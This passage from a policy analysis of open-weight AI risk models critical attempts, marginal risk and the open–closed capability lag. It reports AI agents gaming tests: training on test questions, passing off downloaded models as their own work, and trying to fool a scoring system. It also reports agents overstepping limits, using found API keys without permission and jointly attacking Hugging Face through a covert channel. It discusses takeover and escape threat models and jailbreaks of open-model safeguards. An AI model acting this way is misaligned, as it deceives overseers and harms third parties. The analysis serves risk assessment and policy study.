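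So far, these agents have mostly caught up with what developers had already done to models with three or four billion weights. Improving a model with a trillion weights beyond its developer's best version is much harder, and nobody can do it with $20 of computation. In the near term, automated research is likely to help most with steps that cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, which many people can afford but don't have the skill to carry out. For steps that cost millions, chips would still be the main limit unless the agents also discover much more efficient ways to train.

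Automation also makes it harder for builders to know what they have made. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on the test questions, or downloaded a finished model and presented it as their own work. Others found API keys (passwords for paid AI services) and used them without permission to generate training data. A builder who asks an agent to improve a model may therefore get one that is weaker than its test score suggests, or that was trained on data they never approved.

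## Whether more actors means more critical attempts

Suppose a developer publishes a model that is above the critical level, or close enough for builders to raise it there. The number of critical attempts is then N × a × c, where N is the number of actors, a is the number of attempts each makes, and c is the share of attempts above the critical level. Using the number of downloads for N would overstate the number of separate chances of catastrophe, because most people who download a very large model can't run it at full strength, and a thousand people who run the same model in the same way haven't taken a thousand separate risks.

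### The factors in the count

N is the number of people and organisations that hold the weights (H) multiplied by the share of them who can run the model at full strength (r). Counting separate chances of failure takes one more factor, m, the share of those actors whose changes or aims create a way to fail that the original model didn't have. If the system is above the critical level, the number of additional chances is

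H × r × m × a

Below that level, no attempt is critical, however many there are.

In an invented example, 100,000 people download a model, and 1% of them can run it at full strength. A tenth of those 1,000 people change it in a way that matters, and each of these 100 actors makes five attempts. That adds 500 chances of failure, far fewer than the number of downloads but far more than one.

Publication most directly affects H, which grows from one company and perhaps a few partners to anyone who wants the files. It also raises m, because the developer can no longer refuse a request or close an account. It could raise or lower a. Nobody shuts down a downstream actor after a bad first try, but a developer with its own data centres can run more copies than almost any outsider. Publication affects c only through what builders add.

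People disagree most about r. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that open-weight models would become less important if developers rapidly increased the computation they use to run models after release. If a model needs a large cluster to do its best work, someone with the weights and one server has only a weak version of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the same trend, with run-time costs that sometimes match those of a small training run. It also describes an opposite trend, because developers can now compress abilities that used to need a cloud data centre into small models that run on consumer hardware.

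Both trends are real, and which matters more depends on the task. Getting instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory errors takes very little computation, so r could be close to 1. An attempt by AI systems to take control of the world would probably need a great many copies working for a long time, which few downstream actors could pay for.

Carlsmith argues that anyone who avoids disaster only because an AI system can't do something is making a kind of critical try, one that depends on the system really being unable to do it. A developer that publishes a model because it concluded from tests that c is zero is therefore making one large try of this kind, which fails if the tests were wrong or somebody later builds a much better scaffold.

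### Shared flaws and separate ones

Downstream versions of a model have a lot in common, so their failures aren't independent. Let s be the probability that the base model has a flaw that would cause an irrecoverable failure. Let d be the probability that any one actor adds such a failure, through a change to the weights, a careless scaffold or a bad instruction. If n actors each run a version, nothing goes wrong only if the base model has no such flaw, which has probability 1 − s, and none of the actors adds one, which has probability (1 − d)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

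1 − (1 − s)(1 − d)^n

If s and d are both 0.5%, the chance is about 1% for one actor and 40% for a hundred, and all of the increase comes from d. In the next table, s stays at 0.5% and d varies.

| Number of actors | d = 0 | d = 0.01% | d = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 99% |

The column with d = 0 represents unmodified copies that everyone runs as the developer did. Either all the copies have the flaw or none do, so a thousand users create no more risk than the developer did alone. This is the best reason to doubt that open release necessarily multiplies critical attempts.

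The same reasoning applies to ignorance about how AI works. Carlsmith imagines a scientific experiment near a supervolcano, where the evidence leaves a 10% chance of setting off an eruption. The 10% comes from uncertainty about the geology, so every way of doing the experiment may be safe, or none may be. If a hundred teams ran the experiment, their risks wouldn't be independent. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that ordinary training produces AI systems that secretly seek power should likewise put most of that 10% into s, since the result is probably much the same for every actor who uses the same methods.

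One of the formula's assumptions that don't hold in practice is that a shared flaw always causes a failure. A real flaw may cause one only in unusual situations, which some copy is more likely to encounter when there are more copies. If each copy of a flawed model had a 1% chance of encountering such a situation, the risk from the shared flaw would be 0.005% with one copy and about 0.3% with a hundred. So adding unmodified copies can increase this risk, but never above 0.5%, the chance that the flaw exists.

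Downstream actors also don't fail independently. Many of them use the same datasets and software, and a single tool produced more than half of the new models with weakened refusals in early 2026. If a hundred actors relied on five tools, and any added failure came from the tools, the exponent in the formula would be 5 instead of 100, and the chance of failure would be about 3% instead of 40%.

Actors also vary in how careful they are. One reckless actor with a 10% chance of causing a disaster adds about ten times as much risk as 99 careful actors combined, if each of them has a 0.01% chance. A release used mainly by competent companies could therefore be much safer than one with fewer users, a handful of whom are reckless.

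The formula also leaves out how people respond to failures and near misses. They might learn from near misses or contain a failure before it spreads, so d has to mean the chance of an uncontained failure. No one has measured d for a system near the critical level. For a thousand actors to add less than 1% to the total risk, d would have to be below about one in 100,000, and it is hard to imagine a test that could confirm such a low rate for something that has never happened.

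Finally, shared flaws make at least one failure less likely than separate flaws would, but they make a mass failure more likely. With d at zero and a thousand copies, there is one chance in 200 that every copy is flawed. That matters because people might survive a thousand dangerous malfunctions spread over ten years but not a thousand in the same week.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

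A closed developer can multiply attempts without any downstream actors. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

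Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluation group METR and Greenblatt for the safety organisation Redwood Research. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the intended vulnerability. The trouble began when agents got stuck on these impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat.

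All the agents installed software from the same internal repository. Late on 8 July, one of them discovered that it could create folders there and used a folder's name to ask other agents for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They spent the next few days on joint projects to fool it.

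One of these projects led the agents to Hugging Face in search of clues about the scoring. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% quickly joined in.

There was one actor here, but the number of attempts could be tens of thousands, if each run counts, or close to one. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They started with separate tasks, but by 11 July most of those on the board were working on the same attack. OpenAI had designed the runs to be independent, but they stopped being so when the agents found a way to communicate.

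The agents didn't all behave the same way, however, even though they shared a model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that read the board, judged the attack to be unethical and refused to take part. Some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. One would expect this if a shared flaw makes failure likely but not certain in each copy.

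How people run a model may matter as much as any change to its weights. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold with the software and system prompt that ChatGPT uses. If d fell by the same factor in the earlier example, the total risk would be about 1% for a hundred careful actors, instead of 40% for a hundred careless ones. OpenAI had run the evaluation without these protections. Each downstream actor would choose whether to add similar ones, and nobody could require them to.

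The agents also achieved more together than any of them could have alone. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, after "recruiters" on the board pressured them. A lone agent could not have done some of these experiments, because they might have ended its run before it could use the result. More copies can therefore increase c as well as a, since a large group may be above the critical level even when each member is below it.

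Neither account gives reason to think that the agents could have disempowered humanity, so this was probably an ordinary attempt, though a very serious one. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, after agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. It then began stopping the runs and later quarantined the research model's weights.

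OpenAI expects open models to have comparable abilities soon. Few downstream actors could afford to run tens of thousands of agents for days, but someone running a smaller group of agents could leave it running, and nobody else could quarantine the weights.

The percentages are less certain than they look. Wijk and colleagues had six days to study over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The model made mistakes and had taken part in the attack. The two accounts agree on the main events.

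### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

How much the number of actors matters also depends on how AI systems might overpower people. Carlsmith's four kinds of decisive strategic advantage have quite different implications for open release.

In the unilateral kind, one AI agent could take over without help from any other, so disaster requires only that this agent tries. If many actors build such agents, each agent adds another chance that one of them will try. Carlsmith counts copies with the same aim and a common lineage as one agent, so there can be far fewer agents than copies. Fine-tuning a model may create a new agent, but only if it changes the model's goals. Copies that each care only about their own fate are also separate agents, even with identical weights. Changes to a model's goals therefore matter much more here than the number of downloads.

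Carlsmith wants people to prevent unilateral advantages by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system. Wide access to capable models might help if defenders use them well. But the more a world relies on AI for its defence, the more likely it is to face the next kind of advantage.

The coordination kind exists when a set of AI agents could take over if they cooperated, and they are able to cooperate. Carlsmith thinks this is harder to avoid, because people may need some powerful agents to restrain others, and those agents together could hold more power than the people who depend on them. Every member has to join in, which should be harder if the agents come from unrelated developers with different training. A single popular base model could make it easier. In July, agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, and Wijk and colleagues suggest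 this may be because the agents were copies of the same model or similar ones. A world with a thousand actors might therefore be more exposed if they all used one base model than if they used fifty.

One way to stop agents from coordinating is to cut the channels between them. OpenAI tried this on its own servers and failed, but it could at least find the message board and close it. No one can do that for agents running on private machines in many countries.

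Cutting the channels wouldn't prevent a short-term correlation advantage, in which a set of agents could disempower people if they all sought power within a short period, even without cooperating. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster might prompt many agents to act at once, as might seeing one AI system make a bid for power. The number of actors matters less than how similarly their systems respond to the same event. A shared flaw in a popular base model or a hidden trigger copied from model to model would be particularly dangerous here.

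Long-term correlation is similar, but spread over a longer period. One agent might escape from a laboratory and start copying itself, and an unrelated one might do the same in another country six months later. Carlsmith thinks people can avoid this kind more easily than the short-term kind, because they have time to deal with the first escape before the second. Whether they have that time depends on how often escapes happen, which depends heavily on the number of careless actors. If there are two escapes a month and each takes three months to contain, people are dealing with six at any time on average. With ten times as many escapes, they would be dealing with sixty, or more if the extra work slowed containment. Open weights also make containment slower, because fixing one copy doesn't fix the others.

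Some routes to disaster don't fit any of the four kinds. A reader replied to Carlsmith that people could lose meaningful control before any AI system gained a decisive advantage, if more capable AI favours arrangements with less human control. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a related risk in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025). In what he calls destabilisation, each AI system more or less does the right thing, but millions of them acting together cause harm. Such cases involve no single attempt to count. The total amount of deployment matters, and both open and closed developers add to it.

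### Whether each builder makes a further critical attempt

The claim that every builder makes a further critical attempt needs four premises:

1. The published model is above the critical level, or builders can raise it there.
2. Many builders can run it at full strength.
3. Each builder's work adds a chance of failure that isn't already present in the base model or in other builders' work.
4. One failure is enough, because nobody could contain it.

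As far as anyone knows, no published model is above the critical level yet, so the claim is about future releases. Unless compression improves a great deal, probably no more than thousands of builders could run such a model at full strength.

There is decent evidence that builders add failures of their own, since fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards and occasionally makes a model broadly misaligned. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that only the size of the community able to fine-tune limits the number of derivatives. That is true of uploads, but most uploads are compressed copies or close relatives of other models, so counting uploads greatly overstates the number of separate chances of failure. Whether anyone could contain a failure is the least certain premise, because it depends on how strong the defenders are at the time.

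In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, N grows even without open release. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that if all the powerful actors held back, that would only delay the time when much weaker ones can build a system that could destroy the world. On this view, publishing weights brings that time forward, which could be very harmful if people needed the extra years to learn how to make such systems safe.

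The rival position is that open release only widens the set of actors who could make a critical attempt, after a closed developer has already made the first. Its premises are:

1. Closed developers reach each level of capability first.
2. The first critical attempt will therefore happen inside one of their companies.
3. If that attempt fails, nobody will be left to make another. If it goes well, people will have time to prepare before open models catch up.
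4. People who hold open weights can use a frontier model but can't improve on it.

Scott Alexander argues something close to this in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models are aligned, he expects them to use those months to warn people and plan a defence, so he thinks the takeover threat from open weights is limited. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who supports open weights but believes AI may soon be very dangerous, makes a similar case on his blog. He expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a frontier company while it tests a new model, as it did in July. He argues that open models appear only after testing and after similar closed models have been available for a while, so he worries more about leaks.

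*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats a model's performance p as a function of the money i spent on computation to train it, p = f(i). Better algorithms and cheaper chips raise f over time. This makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more actors can reach it. It also lets a given budget buy more performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead. The biggest spenders therefore usually acquire a new capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals.

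The basic model assumes that actors can use only the capabilities of models they train themselves. Publishing a model's weights removes that limit, since people can download a model they could not yet afford to train. Actors still gain the capability in the same order, but the gap between the first and the thousandth can shrink from years to months. Pilz and colleagues also describe cases where the leaders lose their advantage, for example when further training stops making a model more useful. Some dangerous abilities may also appear first in small specialised models, which need much less computation.

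Closed developers' lead is also smaller than it used to look. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models in July 2026. But even if an open developer took the lead, it would almost certainly run its new model in-house before publishing it. So the first critical attempt is very likely to be a developer's own, whether or not that developer later publishes the weights. The main exception is when a developer publishes a model it thinks is below the critical level and a builder then raises the model above that level. Cursor's improvements to an open model show that a well-funded builder can sometimes add a lot of capability, at least in programming.

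The rival position is much weaker on what happens after the first critical attempt. A developer may run a system above the critical level without recognising it, in which case the months of lead time would provide no warning. And one success doesn't make the next attempt safe. Carlsmith points out that if a failure must never happen, people have to avoid it on the first try and on every later one. A company might succeed on the first attempt because it monitored its agents closely, but someone who later ran an equally capable open model without monitoring might fail.

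Suppose the closed developer's attempt has a chance f of ending in disaster, and a later open release to a hundred actors carries the 40% risk from the earlier example. The total risk is then 1 − (1 − f)(1 − 0.4). If f is 50%, the total is 70%, so the release adds 20 percentage points. If f is 1%, the total is about 41%, so the release adds about 40. The safer the closed developers are, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from those who follow them. People who trust the leading companies therefore have more reason to worry about later attempts than people who expect the first attempt to fail, unless the companies' systems can protect everyone else.

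Some of the people whom open release enables to make a critical attempt would therefore make one, provided that the model is above the critical level or builders could raise it to that level. But there would be far fewer separate chances than builders, and most of the added risk would probably come from a minority who change the model's goals, run it without monitoring, or connect large numbers of agents.

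### Why misuse needs its own count

People differ in what they want even when they run identical models. Unmodified copies of a model add little risk of accidental failure, but a copy used by someone who wants to cause a pandemic adds a new chance of disaster.

Downloads don't all add the same amount of risk. People who want to do harm look for a suitable model, and Gleave expects them to tend to choose the most vulnerable one. Once a model is easy to get, the risk is about the same whether a thousand harmless people have it or ten million. The risk depends on how many people would try to use it for mass murder. If 20 people try and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%.

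Publication affects both of those numbers. It gives access to people whom a company would have blocked, and *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* emphasises that they can download an open model anonymously. According to the essay, many individual attackers are disturbed people whose behaviour is hard to predict, and the unskilled ones may gain the most from AI. Publication also gives each attacker more time to succeed. Keeping a model closed doesn't stop every attacker. Gleave describes how a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. But Anthropic identified the group and disrupted the campaign.

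Alexander finds misuse of open-weight models more troubling than the threat of AI takeover from them, but he expects early, smaller attacks to provoke a response before a catastrophe. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups is zero. AI will presumably make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should alarm governments first. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack before a catastrophic one. Even if a first attack led governments to ban further releases, the model that helped the attacker would still be available to the next one.

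The time needed to develop a defence also matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that capable models could help people quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, and that a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a single success by one of the 20 people in the example could kill millions before anyone had a vaccine, and the other 19 would still have the model. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

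## What a release adds when other models already exist

People can already download many open-weight models. If a criminal can get the same help from one of them, a new release may change very little. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Developers often cite it when they decide to publish. Critics reply that many releases can together add a lot of risk, even if each adds only a little.

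### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for judging whether open models make a particular kind of misuse worse:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
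4. Look for evidence that open models add risk despite those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

In one example, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated tools that find software flaws, because attackers already had good ones and defenders could use the same tools. In another, they judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, non-experts could then run it on a laptop, and good defences looked hard to build. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

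The conclusion about software flaws depended on what models could do in early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. In 2026 an open model can write working attacks on a web browser, so following the same steps could now lead to a different conclusion.

The framework covers only deliberate misuse, and Kapoor and colleagues explicitly exclude AI takeover. Accidental failures need a different comparison, because a new base model that is no more capable than existing ones adds little for a criminal but may have a dangerous flaw of its own. Suppose two unrelated base models are both above the critical level, and each has the 0.5% chance of a shared flaw from the earlier calculation. The chance that at least one is flawed is about 1%, even though the second model added no new ability.

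### The case of Inkling

Thinking Machines asked whether publishing Inkling would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. It considered threats including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and ordinary harmful content. In its tests, including the fine-tuning study, Inkling was roughly level with those models.

Thinking Machines did not treat that as sufficient, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make an existing harmful ability easier to use. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

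The conclusion is plausible, at least for hacking. The Chinese developer Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 a month before Inkling came out. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found it about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February. A hacker who could already download GLM-5.2 probably gained little from Inkling.

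The steps on defences are harder to fill in because Thinking Machines mostly describes plans, such as supporting defenders and widening access in stages. In its call for grant applications, the company also lists estimating marginal risk as an open research problem, so it doesn't regard its own method as settled.

The models in the baseline also helped produce Inkling. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final phase of training. A comparison of abilities at release can't show how one open model makes the next one easier to build.

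### Small steps and a rising total

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack starts at 1%, and every developer follows the rule that no release may raise the existing risk by more than a tenth.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00% | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 1.46% | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
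| 10th | 2.36% | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |
| 20th | 6.12% | 6.73% | 10% | 573% |

All twenty releases pass, but the risk is nearly seven times what it was. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes this complaint about gpt-oss, which OpenAI had compared with existing models. It calls that standard a moving target and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

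The problem can arise even without growth. If five developers publish equally capable models in the same month, the five releases together may make a large difference, but each developer can truthfully say that its own release made no difference because the other four would have been available anyway.

For a developer deciding about a single release, the existing level of risk is still the right baseline. If thousands of people already have an equally dangerous model, withholding another one protects nobody from the first. For a government that can influence all twenty releases, the relevant figures are in the last column of the table.

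Even for a single developer, the reply works only if the existing models are as easy to get, run and misuse as the new one. A closed model behind filters doesn't meet that condition. The release must also not prompt other releases. If rivals will train on the new model's output, or publish their own models because this developer did, some of the risk they add counts toward this release. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison at the moment of release can't determine how much harm a model will do after people have fine-tuned it.

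Some open-weight releases are also much more capable than the open models before them. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports Anthropic's results on a hundred tasks that involve taking control of open-source programs. GLM-5.2 succeeded at none of them, while its successor GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August 2026, succeeded at 4%. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded at 6%. GLM-5.3 therefore added a lot to what criminals could already download, even though it didn't surpass the best closed model.

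### How far open models trail closed ones

The difference between those two baselines depends on the open–closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers measure it in several ways:

- The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability and averages the lag over several months.
- Mozilla uses METR's data on the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.
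- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on another general index and finds the first public closed model that reached it.
- CAISI runs its own general tests, some of which it keeps private. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one of the results.
- The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, tests only hacking. It published results in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) in December.
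- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, describes an Epoch AI index that also covers only hacking.

| Source, 2026 | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General index | Best available since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task | Overall trend | 4.4 months |
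| CAISI, July | General tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's spring tests | General tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Long simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

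Part of the spread in the estimates comes from the tests used. Developers can tune a model for well-known public benchmarks, and the easier ones no longer separate the best models. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above the 90.9% of Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written. These results are a good reason to give the longer estimates some weight.

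Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows each day until somebody publishes a better open model. A model's lag is therefore shortest on the day it is released.

The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so Mozilla's figure of a 4.4-month lag means that they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in less than a year if both trends continued. But Mozilla calls its method simplified, and other measurements don't show such rapid convergence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025, and Epoch found an average of four months the following May. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking was 6 to 10 months through most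 of 2025. It fell to 4 to 7 months in July 2026 and has roughly held since.

Open models can become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the jobs that companies pay Anthropic for. On Raschka's index, the lag shrank only modestly, from 130 days for R1 at release to 95 days for Kimi K3. The blogger Zvi, who remarked in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now", put that model four to six months behind.

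These figures exclude unreleased models. If a company finishes a model three months before anyone outside can use it, its lead over open models is three months longer than the table shows. The lag suggests that an open model would probably reach the critical level within a year of the first closed one, but it can't be used to predict when any model will get there.

### Whether equal scores mean equal harm

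In July 2026 Kimi K3 beat the leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse than the best models on hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could write attack code for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

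The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the output would have contained few examples of hacking. If this is right, filters on closed models can slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones. The explanation remains speculative, and any delay was short. In Anthropic's later tests on the same set of Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56.

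An open model may also be more dangerous than a closed one with the same test score. Government testers switch off the filters around closed models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers can't. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI and CAISI also found that recent open models' safeguards did little to prevent hacking.

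Open models are often cheaper too. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than the other two, but someone with $85 could run it about 70 times.

People misuse closed models as well. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also ran on closed models, inside the company that made those models. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe, because people have found ways around the safeguards of hosted models. A fair estimate of the harm an open release adds would therefore subtract the harm criminals already do with closed models. Nobody has a good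 figure for the harm done with closed models, partly because companies know only about the misuse they detect.

### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

In his August 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people worried about AI should not campaign to ban open weights yet. He expects such a campaign to fail and use up political goodwill. He would rather make an honest prediction and let governments act after the first small disaster, which he calls a foreshock. He applies this only to misuse, because an AI system planning a takeover would try to give no warning. To guard against a takeover by an open-weight model, he relies mainly on the closed developers' six-month head start.

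Measurements of the lag mostly fall within a few months of Alexander's figure. But the head start helps only if closed developers notice the danger and their own systems are aligned, and Alexander says nobody currently knows how to align AI.

Anthropic did notice the hacking abilities of its model Mythos Preview. It announced the model in April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders under Project Glasswing, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. Defenders therefore had a warning and used the time, though nobody knows how many flaws remained.

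Finding a flaw protects users only once they have the fix. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from a fix to the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 on six recent Firefox releases. For roughly $1,000 per release, the model produced an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. As defenders find more flaws, they also give attackers more fixes to study before users get the update, unless they can shorten the delay.

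Alexander cites the September 11 attacks, COVID and the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that society reacts after a disaster. The first two were huge, so they are weak evidence about how governments would respond to a small disaster. The attack on Hugging Face was small, but the response on open weights has been modest. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models, and that the framework reportedly did not cover open ones. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. The attack is an imperfect test of how governments would respond to a small disaster involving open models, because closed models carried it out.

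The autumn of 2026 was a better test. In early October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, with little public evidence of change. Black October, a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, followed. At the end of the month Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. Security teams were under strain, and the main response he described was to patch as fast as possible. This fits Alexander's prediction that society can survive a wave of hacking, but doesn't yet support his prediction that governments will then ban open weights.

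Alexander worries that there may be no small biological attack before a catastrophic one. If AI-assisted attempts happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, and AI takes w years to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand, the chance of no attempt in that period is e^(−λw). If the period is one year, that chance is about 61% with one attempt every two years and about 2% with four attempts a year. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would make an early warning more likely. But a failed attempt might alarm no one, or investigators might never learn that AI had helped. So λ should count only the attempts that people notice and take seriously, which are probably much rarer.

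He also expects hacking alone to get governments' attention. It might, but a government alarmed by hacking could respond with rules that cover only hacking, not biological abilities.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between learning what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and the moment when they can do it. People can use this time to prepare. Toner argues that nobody can keep a fixed level of ability out of reach for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls so quickly. A government that tried would have to watch more and more people and machines, with less and less success. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling who has an ability becomes less feasible as the number of developers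 grows, and it urges more effort on reducing the harm the ability does once it has spread.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a new ability, which Toner supports for limited periods. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting the ability earlier, for example by testing how much current models help beginners with biology. If they forecast an ability twelve months before the first closed model has it, and open models follow five months after the closed model, defenders have seventeen months to prepare.

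Whether that is enough time depends on the defence. A software company can fix a browser in weeks. Persuading DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers, or teaching water utilities to handle new kinds of attack, might take a year or more. If Amodei is right, a defence against a new pandemic virus would take years, so a buffer of seventeen months would be far too short. Toner's suggestions for biology therefore include measures that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as broader vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment.

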